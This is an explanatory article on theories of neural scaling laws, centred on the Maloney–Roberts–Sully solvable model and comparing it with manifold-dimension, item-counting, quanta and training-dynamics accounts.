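# The Maloney–Roberts–Sully model and other theoretical explanations of neural scaling laws

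## What does the Maloney–Roberts–Sully model assume, and what does it predict?

Neural scaling laws are power-law relations between a trained neural network's error and its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), amount of training data and computing budget. The error is measured by the test loss, which is the average error on examples not used in training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, each relation is a straight line whose steepness gives the scaling exponent. Engineers use these laws to plan large language models, because they can forecast the loss of a large training run from a series of small ones. Theorists have offered several rival explanations for why the laws hold.

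Most of them try to explain one formula. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (word pieces) of web text. Write N for the number of parameters and T for the amount of data. A single equation then fits their losses:

L(N,T) = [ (N_c/N)^(α_N/α_T) + T_c/T ]^α_T

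Here N_c and T_c are constants of the fit, and the exponents α_N and α_T are about 0.076 and 0.095. When data is plentiful, the term in T vanishes and the loss falls slowly as a power of N, by about 5 percent for each doubling of the parameters. When the model is huge and data is scarce, the loss falls as a power of T. If the data is held fixed while the model grows, the loss levels off at a value that depends only on T. Likewise, if the model is held fixed while the data grows, the loss levels off at a value that depends only on N. To keep the loss from leveling off, one has to raise both. In the fit of Kaplan and colleagues, the data had to grow roughly fivefold whenever the model grew eightfold.

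In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) looked for the simplest statistical model that has both the power law and the plateau and can still be solved by hand. In 2022, Alexander Maloney was at McGill University, Daniel Roberts at MIT and the software company Salesforce, and James Sully at the University of British Columbia and the AI company Anthropic. Maloney now holds a chair in quantum science at Syracuse University and directs its Institute for Quantum and Information Science (Syracuse University, *Alexander Maloney*).

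### The spectra of real data

The model starts from a property of the data called the covariance spectrum. If we treat each pixel value in a collection of images as a coordinate, the covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The spectrum is the list of this matrix's eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the images along one direction, and the largest is the variance along the direction in which they differ most.

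Maloney and colleagues computed such spectra for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each, and for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles whose tokens they turned into vectors of 768 numbers with the language model GPT-2. In both spectra, from about the tenth eigenvalue on, the I-th eigenvalue falls roughly as I to the power −(1+α), where α is the spectral exponent. The power law ends in a steep drop at the number of samples or the number of coordinates, whichever is smaller. Neither spectrum has a gap after which one could dismiss the remaining directions as noise, so a model always improves a little by learning one more direction.

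The CIFAR-10 spectrum has only 3,072 eigenvalues, but the dataset has 50,000 training images, which raises the question of whether images beyond the first 3,072 are useful. To find out, Maloney, Roberts and Sully mapped 15,000 images into larger feature spaces. A random linear map added only zero eigenvalues, because its outputs were mixtures of the same 3,072 numbers. When they applied a ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero) after the linear map, the power law continued past 3,072, up to the number of features or the number of samples, whichever was smaller.

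A nonlinear map from a small input up to many features is hard to analyse, so Maloney and colleagues instead assumed a hidden space larger than everything else in the problem and mapped linearly down from it. The substitution relies on both maps producing N features whose spectrum follows a power law up to the smaller of N and T. In simulations, the spectra from the linear map did have this shape.

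### Building the model

Each data point consists of M latent features drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The I-th feature has variance λ_I = λ₁/I^(1+α), and M is much larger than N and T.

A teacher, a fixed rule that generates the labels, sums all M latent features with random weights of variance σ_w²/M. Using all of them matters because if the labels depended on only a few, a modest model could find those and have nothing left to learn. Predicting text, by contrast, seems to offer more to learn at every scale.

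The student's inputs are N fixed random linear mixtures of the latent features, rather than the features themselves. It learns only the weights that combine these mixtures into a prediction. It fits these weights by ridge regression on T samples, which minimises the squared error on the training labels plus a penalty on large weights. The ridge parameter sets the strength of this penalty.

The 2022 paper also tries two simpler versions of the model, and neither produces power laws in both N and T. If all directions have equal variance, the loss has no power law. If the data have the right spectrum but the student works directly on the features that define the label, the loss falls as a power of T but not of N, because every feature added to the student also makes the task harder. Separating the world's M features from the student's N features produces the power law in N as well.

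### The solution

In the ridgeless limit, where the penalty tends to zero, and without noise in the labels, the average test loss for N below T is

L = (σ_w²/2M) · Δ(N) / (1 − N/T)

and for N above T it is the mirror image, (σ_w²/2M) · Δ(T) / (1 − T/N). Both hold while N and T are smaller than M.

Δ(N) is the variance in the latent space that a model with N features cannot reach; Δ(T) is the variance that T samples leave unexplored. One can see how it behaves from the equation that fixes it, which after a small rearrangement reads

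Σ_I Nλ_I / (Nλ_I + Δ) = N.

Each term of the sum lies between 0 and 1 and measures how fully the model captures direction I. It is close to 1 where the variance is large and close to 0 far down the tail. N features therefore capture the equivalent of N directions, though the cutoff is gradual. They miss essentially the tail of the spectrum beyond the N-th direction. The variances in this tail fall as I^−(1+α), so their sum falls as N^−α, and the exponent α of the spectrum becomes the exponent of the loss. For very large M the result is Δ(N) = kλ₁/N^α, where the constant k depends only on α. At α = 1, k is about 2.47. The N best directions would leave λ₁/N, so random features miss about two and a half times as much variance as ideal ones.

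Averaging over random data and random features is the hard part of the calculation, because the regression solution contains the inverse of a random matrix. Maloney and colleagues expand the inverse into an infinite series. The average of each term is a sum over all ways of pairing up its Gaussian factors, and each pairing corresponds to a Feynman diagram, a bookkeeping device from particle physics. When N, T and M are all large, the diagrams with crossing lines become negligible. The rest nest inside one another in a regular pattern and add up to a geometric series, which leaves one equation for one unknown. Maloney and colleagues apply this procedure first to the data and then to the random features.

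The result for N > T follows from the N < T case with little further calculation. The matrix of training features is the product of an N-by-M matrix of mixing weights and an M-by-T matrix of data, so transposing it swaps the roles of features and samples. A student with 1,000 features and 4,000 samples therefore has the same average loss as one with 4,000 features and 1,000 samples. Label noise breaks this symmetry because it is added to each sample, not to each feature.

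Language models do not train in the ridgeless limit, however. Kaplan and colleagues stopped training early when data were limited, which restrains the weights much as a ridge does. To imitate this, Maloney and colleagues ran simulations, searched for the best ridge parameter at each N and T, and found that a simple formula fits the outcome:

L = L₀ (1/N + 1/T)^α, with L₀ = kλ₁σ_w²/2M.

It is the 2020 formula with the two exponents set equal, and they fitted it rather than deriving it. Roberts (2022), in slides also titled *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, listed optimisation over the ridge as future work, and the physicist Zhengkang Zhang later solved the model exactly with a ridge. The good match between formulas and simulations checks the algebra but is not evidence about real networks, because the simulations use the same synthetic data.

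### A worked example

Suppose α = 1, T = 4,000 and M is very large, with losses measured in units of L₀. The ridgeless loss is then (1/N) / (1 − N/4,000) for N below 4,000, and the regularised loss is 1/N + 1/4,000.

| Features N | Ridgeless loss | Regularised loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00133 | 0.00125 |
| 2,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00075 |
| 3,000 | 0.00133 | 0.00058 |
| 4,000 | infinite | 0.00050 |
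| 8,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00038 |
| unlimited | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |

The ridgeless column goes down, up and down again. Statisticians call this double descent. Up to 2,000 features the student gains more from reaching new directions than it loses by overfitting. Then the balance tips. Latent directions outside its reach still affect the labels, so to the student they look like noise, and as N approaches T it has just enough freedom to fit all that noise exactly, with enormous weights. Past 4,000 many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, the ridgeless limit selects the one with the smallest weights, and the loss comes down again, eventually below its earlier minimum. (For general α the minimum lies at N = αT/(1+α).)

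With a well-chosen ridge penalty, the peak disappears and every added feature helps. Maloney and colleagues conclude that the peak is an artefact of poor regularisation near N = T. This seems right within their model, because the two columns differ little far from that point.

The regularised column also shows that N and T should grow together. With 4,000 features and 4,000 samples, the loss is 0.00050. Doubling only the features lowers it to 0.00038, and doubling both lowers it to 0.00025, which is as low as an infinitely large model could get on the original 4,000 samples. Each new sample carries information about one more direction of the data, and the student needs one more feature to represent it.

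This agrees with what experimenters had just found for language models. The 2020 fits by Kaplan and colleagues had implied that a tenfold increase in computing budget should go mostly into size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Using three methods, they estimated that the best model size grows as the budget to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, and the best number of tokens as the budget to the power 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. They attributed much of the disagreement with the 2020 fits to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how training steps shrink over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all runs, which made training on less data look worse than it is.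 Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same computing budget.

The agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it might appear. Hoffmann and colleagues divided a computing budget between model size and data, while the 2022 model has no such budget. The two share only the equality of the exponents for size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this equality keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant, at about 20. In the solvable model, the equality follows from the symmetry between features and samples, whatever the data, so the model could not have produced the unequal exponents reported in 2020 even if those had been correct. It also does not predict the ratio of 20.

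Another difference is that the loss in the solvable model can fall to zero, while a language model's loss cannot, because text itself is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues account for this unpredictability by adding a constant to their formula for the loss. A comparison of exponents should therefore use only the part of a language model's loss above that constant.

### When N or T reaches M

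The power law breaks down as N and T approach M, the dimension of the finite latent space. There, a corrected formula fits the simulations better: L₀[(1/N + 1/T)^α − 1/M^α]. If the student has more than M features and the labels contain no noise, its loss falls as T^−α over a long range, then drops faster and reaches zero at T = M. This happens because M features are enough to reconstruct the whole latent space, and M exact labels give M equations for the teacher's M unknown weights. By symmetry, the loss also reaches zero at N = M if T is already above M. If only one of them exceeds M, the loss plateaus at a level set by the other.

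With noisy labels, the loss does not vanish when both N and T exceed M. It equals (σ_ε²/2)/(T/M − 1), where σ_ε² is the noise variance, and falls roughly as 1/T regardless of the spectrum. This change to 1/T scaling slows progress for data with α above 1 but would speed it up for α below 1, as in language, so "breakdown" is a slightly misleading word for it. Maloney and colleagues doubt whether noise that is independent from sample to sample is a fair assumption for models that learn by predicting text.

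Maloney, Roberts and Sully took the success of the 2020 formula as a sign that language models had not come near M, and proposed fitting the corrected formula to larger models to measure M. M is different from the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of directions in which the data vary locally. In their simulations, the intrinsic dimension depends on α and not on M.

### What the model leaves out

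The model assumes that the student is trained to convergence. It uses the student's best weights directly, without modeling the training needed to reach them, so it doesn't predict how loss depends on compute.

The model's features are fixed, whereas a real network's features change as it learns. Maloney and colleagues infer that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws, since their model produces them without it. That is a fair inference about the existence of power laws, but it leaves open whether feature learning sets the exponent in a real network. They use the phrase "power-law in, power-law out" because the model takes its exponent from the data.

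N counts parameters in the 2020 scaling laws but features in the model. A single ReLU layer with N features on 3,072 inputs, for example, has 3,072 × N parameters. The paper links the two counts through extremely wide networks, which behave like linear models with one feature per parameter. Each feature is the rate at which the output changes as its parameter changes. For networks of ordinary width, this holds only approximately.

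The most serious problem for the model comes from a test that Maloney, Roberts and Sully ran themselves. If the linear map from a latent space is a good stand-in for real data passing through a nonlinear network, the scaling law should continue when the synthetic features are used as input to a nonlinear network. They generated synthetic data with 784 input features, passed them through a random ReLU layer 20,000 wide, and trained a linear model on top. For comparison, they did the same with images of sevens and nines from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The ReLU layer lengthened the covariance spectrum of both kinds of data. But the loss on the synthetic data stalled once the number of samples passed 784, while the loss on the digits kept falling as a power law towards the limit of the roughly 12,000 available images.

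They explain that reducing M latent features to 784 inputs discards directions on which the label depends, and that the ReLU layer cannot recover them, though it lengthens the spectrum. A stronger claim is possible because the inputs and labels in this construction are jointly Gaussian. The best possible prediction of the label from the inputs is therefore linear, and no network of any width or depth could reduce the loss below the level where it stalls. With handwritten digits, by contrast, the pixels contain nearly all the information needed to tell a seven from a nine, in a form that nonlinear features can extract. A power-law spectrum is therefore not sufficient for a scaling law. The label must also depend on directions that the network's features can recover from the input, and the 2022 model ensures this by giving the student linear access to the latent space.

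## Do scaling laws come from the geometry of data or from discrete facts and skills?

The Maloney–Roberts–Sully model takes the power-law spectrum of data as given. Two other families of explanation start from what a network has to learn. In the first, the data form a smooth surface, which a larger network can approximate in finer detail. In the second, the data contain many separate facts or skills, a few common and most rare, and a larger network has room for more of them. Both families produce power laws, so evidence favoring one over the other has to come from the exponents.

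### Dividing up a smooth surface

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the textbook problem of approximating a smooth function of d variables, each between 0 and 1. If we divide the d-dimensional unit cube into N small cubes of side s, then N = s^(−d). Approximating the function by a constant in each small cube gives an error proportional to s and a squared error proportional to s². Using a linear function in each cube gives an error proportional to s² and a squared error proportional to s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d), the squared-error loss in the linear case falls as N^(−4/d).

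ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, and Sharma and Kaplan conjecture that a network with N parameters can adjust about N pieces independently. The exponent is also 4/d for cross-entropy, the loss used for language models, because this loss grows with the square of the error near its minimum.

Sharma and Kaplan assume that a trained network maps its inputs to a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface, that has a much lower dimension than the inputs and retains only the information relevant to the task. The relevant d is the dimension of this manifold, not the number of pixels in an image. They estimate it from the activations in the network's last hidden layer, by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. This picture also explains why power laws extend over so many orders of magnitude, because halving the side of the cubes takes 2^d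 times as many parameters, or about 10^15 times as many for d = 50.

The prediction does well on synthetic data. Sharma and Kaplan generated labels with random teacher networks that used between 2 and 19 inputs, trained students of many sizes on unlimited samples, and found that 4 divided by the scaling exponent was close to the measured d. They also added the outputs of two teachers with separate inputs, of dimension 2.98 and 5.31. The dimension of the combined data was roughly the sum of the two, but the exponent followed the larger one alone, as expected if the student models each part separately. This is a fairly demanding test, because applying 4/d to the combined dimension gives the wrong exponent.

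The results are weaker on real data. For small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the scaling exponent agreed well with 4/d, although even the smallest networks overfitted somewhat. The power laws were less clear on three other image datasets. For language, the exponent of 0.076 found by Kaplan and colleagues implies a d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a d of at least 90 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters.

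They count this as consistent because 4/d is a lower bound on the exponent. A function with special structure, like the sum of two teachers, is easier to learn than a generic function of the same dimension. But the test was lenient, since any measured dimension above 53 would have passed. Their estimator is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions, where it usually underestimates the dimension. And when they took all 1,024 tokens from a single passage instead of one from each of many passages, the estimate dropped to about 7, so a single number may not describe the geometry of text.

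### Intrinsic dimension and the spectrum

The very large latent space of the 2022 model is compatible with a low-dimensional manifold, because the size of the latent space, M, is different from the manifold's intrinsic dimension, d. Maloney and colleagues relate d to the spectral exponent α.

They define d so that the average distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as T^(−1/d), where T is the number of samples. The loss in their model falls as T^(−α). If the loss is a fixed power of the neighbour distance, as the manifold argument implies, then d must be proportional to 1/α. Intuitively, a steep spectrum puts most of the variance into the first few directions, so the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface, while a shallow spectrum spreads the variance across many directions.

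To check this, they sampled synthetic latent data and measured the neighbour distances. With M fixed at 3,000, the distances fell roughly as T^(−α/12) for several values of α. With α fixed at 1, changing M made no visible difference. These fits imply d = 12/α, so they support d being proportional to 1/α, but not Sharma and Kaplan's factor of 4.

The claim that d is unrelated to M also holds only for practical sample sizes. All M coordinates vary independently, so with enough samples the neighbour distance must fall as T^(−1/M), which gives a dimension of M. Before that point, standard results on Gaussian distributions with such spectra imply that the distance shrinks only as a power of log T. The fitted dimension should therefore rise slowly as samples are added, and the fitted value of 12 probably reflects the range of T in the simulations.

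The two accounts also differ in whether the task can affect d. Sharma and Kaplan measure d after training, when the network may have discarded information the task does not require. If an image's label depended only on whether its first pixel was on, the trained features would have a dimension of about 1, however complicated the images were. The 2022 model has no such effect because its random features carry no information about the labels.

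### Two regimes and a duality

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the manifold argument from model size to dataset size. If a model fits its training points exactly, its error at a new point depends on the distance to the nearest training point, and this distance shrinks as T^(−1/d). For a piecewise linear fit, the loss again falls roughly as T^(−4/d).

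This is the resolution-limited regime, in which one resource is scarce and the other is effectively unlimited. The exponent depends on the data and is usually below 1. In the variance-limited regime, the abundant resource grows instead. The loss is then close to its plateau, and the remaining excess comes from random fluctuations, whose variance falls as 1/T when data is abundant and as 1/width when the network is very wide. The exponent is therefore 1 for any smooth loss, whatever the data. Bahri and colleagues confirmed this for several datasets and network types.

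They also related the spectrum to the manifold's dimension. A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs, and for a linear model on fixed features, it has the same eigenvalues as the features' covariance matrix. If the kernel has t continuous derivatives and the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold, the n-th eigenvalue is at most about n^−(1+t/d). Waves on a d-dimensional torus illustrate why. The number of waves with frequency below k grows as k^d, so the n-th wave has a frequency of about n^(1/d), and a smooth kernel has small coefficients on high-frequency waves. If the eigenvalues are as large as the bound allows, the spectral exponent α equals t/d, and the power-law spectrum that the 2022 model assumes would come from the geometry of the data.

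For linear models, Bahri and colleagues showed that the resolution-limited exponents for N and T both equal α because of a symmetry between features and samples, which they call a duality. The same symmetry appears in the 2022 model. Their analysis assumed a power law of infinite extent and covered only limiting cases. Maloney and colleagues built on it by keeping M finite and averaging over both the data and the random features, which gave them a formula for any N and T. Their ridgeless loss contains both regimes. When N is far below T, the factor 1/(1 − N/T) is approximately 1 + N/T, so the loss approaches its plateau as 1/T, while the plateau falls as N^(−α). Alexander Atanasov and colleagues have since objected to treating the two regimes as separate.

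Bahri and colleagues' experiments on real images partly support the idea that the exponent comes from the inputs. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader ones left the exponent for data unchanged, while adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it strongly. But the relation to 4/d was less clear on standard image datasets than with synthetic teachers. Trained features also scaled noticeably better than random ones, which is a problem for any theory that derives the exponent from the data alone.

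### Counting items

There is no geometry at all in the model that Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, proposed. Each sample is one item from an infinite list, and item i appears with probability θ_i. The learner memorises the label of every item it has seen and fails on all others. It makes an error on item i if that item comes up in the test, which has probability θ_i, and was absent from all T training samples, which has probability (1−θ_i)^T. The expected error is therefore

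Σ_i θ_i (1−θ_i)^T.

Many kinds of data, including the words of a text, roughly follow Zipf's law, under which an item's frequency is a power of its rank. Suppose the i-th most common item has probability θ_i proportional to i^−(1+α). After T samples, the learner has probably seen the items with θ_i above 1/T, which are about the first n = T^(1/(1+α)) items. The rarer items have a total probability proportional to n^−α, so the error falls as T^(−α/(1+α)).

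This exponent is always below 1. The error instead falls exponentially if there are finitely many equally likely items, and as 1/T if item frequencies decrease exponentially. Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as a description of deep learning. It does not include model size, and its learner never generalises from one item to another.

### Quanta

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply a similar idea to what a network can do. They assume that prediction breaks down into discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. They also assume that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that how often each quantum is used in prediction follows a power law, with the k-th quantum used in proportion to k^−(1+α).

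If every missing quantum adds the same loss each time it is needed, a network that has learned the first n quanta has a loss that exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−α). If every quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and this excess loss falls as N^(−α). If a quantum must be used a fixed number of times in the training data before a network can learn it, n grows only as T^(1/(1+α)), as in Hutter's model, and the excess loss falls as T^(−α/(1+α)). Model size and data therefore have different exponents, whereas the 2022 model gives them the same one.

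Michaud and colleagues built a toy task that satisfies the theory's assumptions. It has 500 subtasks with power-law frequencies, and in each one a network must say whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 is odd or even. Small networks learned each subtask rather abruptly, while the loss averaged over all subtasks fell as a smooth power law. The exponents agreed less well with the theory. With α = 0.4, the theory predicted that the loss would fall with the number of training steps to the power −0.29, but the measured power was −0.45. Rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than their frequencies implied.

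Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found an even larger discrepancy with two such subtasks. The one that was ten times rarer took only about twice as long to learn. In their simplified model of training, the effect of frequency on learning time depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Learning time was roughly inversely proportional to frequency with plain gradient descent, but with Adam it grew more slowly as frequency fell. A power law over frequencies therefore does not by itself determine the exponent for training time.

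The evidence from language models is even thinner. Michaud and colleagues measured a scaling exponent for model size of 0.083 in the Pythia models, after leaving out the largest, which did not fit the trend. If the theory is right, the frequencies of quanta should fall as rank to the power −1.083. To look for quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those whose gradients pointed in similar directions. Many groups were coherent, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, which they consider consistent with the predicted −1.083 because their margin of error is at least 0.2.

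The agreement is weaker than it looks. The exponent of the loss is the magnitude of the slope minus 1, so a slope of −1.24 implies an exponent of 0.24, nearly three times the measured one. When they applied the same method to the toy task, where the true slope was −1.4, they got about −1.1, so the measurement is too crude to be evidence for or against the theory.

Predictions of most individual tokens also improved gradually across several model sizes rather than in one jump. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if predicting such a token draws on many quanta, but they acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation and say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

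### The same spectrum with different exponents

If the items in Hutter's model have Zipf frequencies, they have essentially the same power-law spectrum as the Gaussian data of the 2022 model. Each item can be written as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of that item and 0 everywhere else. The matrix of average products of pairs of coordinates is then diagonal, with the frequencies θ_i on the diagonal. Subtracting the mean to get the covariance matrix barely affects the tail of the spectrum, so the eigenvalues there follow essentially the same power law as the frequencies.

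Both kinds of data can be given the same teacher, which has a random weight for each coordinate, and the same student, a ridgeless linear regression with unlimited features. On one-hot data, this student behaves like Hutter's learner. It learns the exact weight of every item it has seen and leaves the others at zero, so its squared error is proportional to Hutter's sum. On Gaussian data, its squared error is proportional to Δ(T). The error falls as T^(−α/(1+α)) for one-hot data and as T^(−α) for Gaussian data. For α = 1, the unexplained fraction of the label's variance is about 0.69/√T for one-hot data and 1.5/T for Gaussian data.

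| Training samples T | Gaussian data | One-hot data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.00015 | 0.0069 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000015 | 0.00069 |

Reducing the unexplained fraction to 1 percent takes about 150 Gaussian samples but about 4,800 one-hot samples. Fewer Gaussian samples are needed because each has a component along every direction, so it gives the student a new equation involving all the weights, and T samples determine roughly the first T directions. A one-hot sample covers a single item, usually one the student has already learned. Ten thousand one-hot samples contain only about 140 different items.

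The exponent for model size does not change. With unlimited data, the loss of a linear student depends on the data only through the averages of products of coordinates, which are the same in both cases up to the small correction for the mean. The loss therefore falls as N^(−α) in both cases, the same exponent that Michaud and colleagues derive. However, the duality between features and samples fails for one-hot data. So the covariance spectrum is enough to predict how a linear model improves with size, but predicting how it improves with data also requires knowing whether each sample is informative about many directions or few.

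Comparing the exponents for model size and data in real networks could in principle decide between the accounts, but in language the exponents are so small that the predictions nearly coincide. If the exponent for size is 0.083, the 2022 model predicts 0.083 for data and the quanta model predicts 0.077. Kaplan and colleagues had measured a larger exponent for data than for size, which fits neither model. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and judged the results too messy to support or contradict their model.

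### Hierarchies, joint laws and a common model

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) argue in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* that both approaches miss the structure of language. They say that memorisation cannot explain how networks generalise, and that models with fixed features, including the 2022 model, are too limited to explain the success of modern networks. They generate data with a multi-level artificial grammar in which each symbol expands into several symbols at the level below, and the expansion rules at one level have Zipf-distributed frequencies.

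When the task is to recover the symbol at the top of the hierarchy, the error eventually falls as T^(−α/(1+α)), as in Hutter's model, but only after a delay that grows with the hierarchy's depth. Experiments with convolutional networks closely matched this prediction. When the task is to predict the next token, the hierarchy sets the overall exponent, and the Zipf frequencies affect only the details of the curve. Language models are trained to predict the next token, so if real text resembles this grammar, the frequencies of facts or skills would not predict how fast the models improve.

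The quanta model has nevertheless proved useful for fitting losses when text is scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on 100 to 400 million unique tokens. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues adds separate terms for size and data, which implies that extra data helps small and large models equally. In these experiments it helped large models more. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a law they call SoftQ:

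L = E + [ A/N^ρ + B/T^(ρ/(1+α)) ]^(α/ρ)

T is the number of unique tokens, E is the loss that remains with unlimited resources, A and B are constants, and ρ sets how sharply the bottleneck shifts from size to data. They fitted each law to the three smaller data budgets and used it to predict the losses at 400 million tokens. The typical error was 0.006 for SoftQ, 0.031 for the additive formula, and 0.015 for the version with ρ = 1, which comes from later work by Michaud.

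This is good evidence that size and data interact, but not that networks learn discrete skills. With ρ = 1, the law differs from the regularised formula of the 2022 model mainly in the power of T inside the bracket. The 2020 formula of Kaplan and colleagues has the same coupled form. Xu and colleagues left both formulas out of their comparison. SoftQ also assumes the quanta model's relation between the two exponents instead of testing it.

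The geometric and discrete pictures can be compatible. Ari Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives both from percolation theory, the mathematics of how random links between neighbouring points join them into clusters. Near the threshold at which a giant cluster first forms, cluster sizes follow a power law, and each cluster acts as a separate subtask, much like a quantum. Above the threshold, one cluster contains most of the data, and learning means approximating a function on a single manifold. Brill tested the theory on toy datasets from percolation simulations, so it remains open which regime describes natural text, or whether text lies between them.

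## What changes when training time is counted?

The compute needed to train a neural network is roughly proportional to its size times the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, one has to choose between a larger model and a longer run. The Maloney–Roberts–Sully model cannot be used to make this choice, because Maloney and colleagues solve directly for the fully trained student. Accounting for training time requires tracking how the weights change during training.

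### Gradient descent on power-law data

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, added training time to nearly the same model. Gradient descent trains the student's weights over a time t, which is in effect the number of steps.

When N and T are unlimited, the student learns each latent direction independently. The error in the I-th weight shrinks as e^(−λ_I t), because the gradient along a direction is proportional to the variance of the data along it. It therefore learns directions with large eigenvalues first. Learning direction I takes time proportional to 1/λ_I, or I^(1+α). With α = 1, the tenth direction takes 100 times as long as the first.

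After time t, the student has learned about the first t^(1/(1+α)) directions. The remaining loss depends on how much of the label lies in the other directions, and the dynamical model has a separate exponent, β, for this. If the teacher's weight on direction I has a typical size of I^(−β), that direction contributes I^(−(1+α+2β)) to the variance of the label, and all directions beyond the n-th together contribute about n^(−(α+2β)). The 2022 teacher gives all directions weights of equal variance, so β = 0 and the remainder falls as n^(−α).

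Model size and training time have different exponents because the number of directions learned grows more slowly with time than with size. N features capture about N directions and T samples about T, but training for time t captures only about t^(1/(1+α)). For the 2022 teacher, the loss falls as N^(−α) when size is the bottleneck, as T^(−α) when data is, and as t^(−α/(1+α)) when time is. The exponent for time has the same form as Hutter's exponent for data because a direction of variance λ takes about 1/λ steps to learn, much as an item of frequency θ takes about 1/θ samples to appear.

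With finite N and T, the random features and random data couple the directions to one another. Bordelon and colleagues handle this coupling with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces the influence of all the other directions with an averaged feedback. At infinite time, their equations recover the final losses of the earlier models. At finite times, they show when the two regimes of Bahri and colleagues occur. The gap between a finite model and an infinitely large one shrinks as 1/N early in training, whatever the data, and late in training as a power of N whose exponent depends on the data and the teacher.

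### Splitting a computing budget

Let the budget be C = N·t, with data unlimited. The loss is then roughly N^(−α) plus t^(−α/(1+α)) for the 2022 teacher, and the best split keeps the two terms in a fixed proportion, so t must grow as N^(1+α). It follows that

N ∝ C^(1/(2+α)), t ∝ C^((1+α)/(2+α)), L ∝ C^(−α/(2+α)).

With α = 1, the best N grows as C^(1/3), the best t grows as C^(2/3), and the loss falls as C^(−1/3). Eight times as much compute therefore allows twice as many features and four times as many steps, which halves the loss. If N and t grew at the same rate instead, the loss would fall only as C^(−1/4).

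This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2022 advice to grow N and T equally, because T is the number of distinct samples and t is the number of steps the student takes with them. For a student with 1,000 features and 1,000 samples at α = 1, learning the thousandth direction takes about a million times as long as learning the first. Doubling the features requires twice the samples under the 2022 rule and four times the steps under the dynamical rule. Both rules can hold at once if training goes over each sample twice as many times as before.

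Large language models, however, mostly train in a single pass, so each step uses fresh data and the number of tokens is proportional to t. This makes the dynamical model the closer counterpart of the Chinchilla finding that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. In this model, the two rates become equal only as α tends to zero. At α = 0.083, model size would grow as C^0.48 and training time as C^0.52, well within the range that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated. Bordelon and colleagues also note that other researchers had found a larger asymmetry in the same direction in networks trained on images.

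The match for language rests on an assumption about α. The best split depends only on the spectrum, but the scaling exponent for size also depends on the teacher, so a small scaling exponent does not imply a small α. Bordelon and colleagues, for example, trained residual networks to tell animate from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5M, an enlarged synthetic version of CIFAR-10. At the start of training, the eigenvalues of the network's kernel fell as I^(−2.0), so α = 1, but the part of the task left unexplained by the first n directions fell only as n^(−0.15).

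With the 2022 teacher, the loss would have fallen as n^(−1). The real labels put far more weight on low-variance directions (β is about −0.43), so inferring the scaling exponent for size from the spectrum alone would overestimate it almost sevenfold. A power-law spectrum still produces a power-law loss on this task, but with a different exponent. Given both measured exponents, the theory predicts that the loss falls as C^(−0.05). Linearised versions of the networks, whose features stay fixed, followed this prediction closely. Ordinary networks, which learn features, improved substantially faster.

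### Reusing data

When training reuses the same samples, the weights adapt to chance patterns in those samples as well as to the teacher. In the dynamical model, the gap between test loss and training loss grows gradually. It is proportional to 1/T at first, and it takes longer to appear with more data. If N exceeds T, the training loss eventually falls exponentially towards zero while the test loss levels off. The test loss can also rise again, so stopping early or penalizing large weights helps.

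Bordelon and colleagues saw the same pattern in small transformers trained on WikiText. Wider models always did better with 100 million tokens and no repetition, but with 5 million tokens they could overfit and do worse. Averaging the predictions of several small models does not overcome the limit set by their size. It removes the random variation between them, but they all miss the same faint directions, so the computation is better used to train one larger model.

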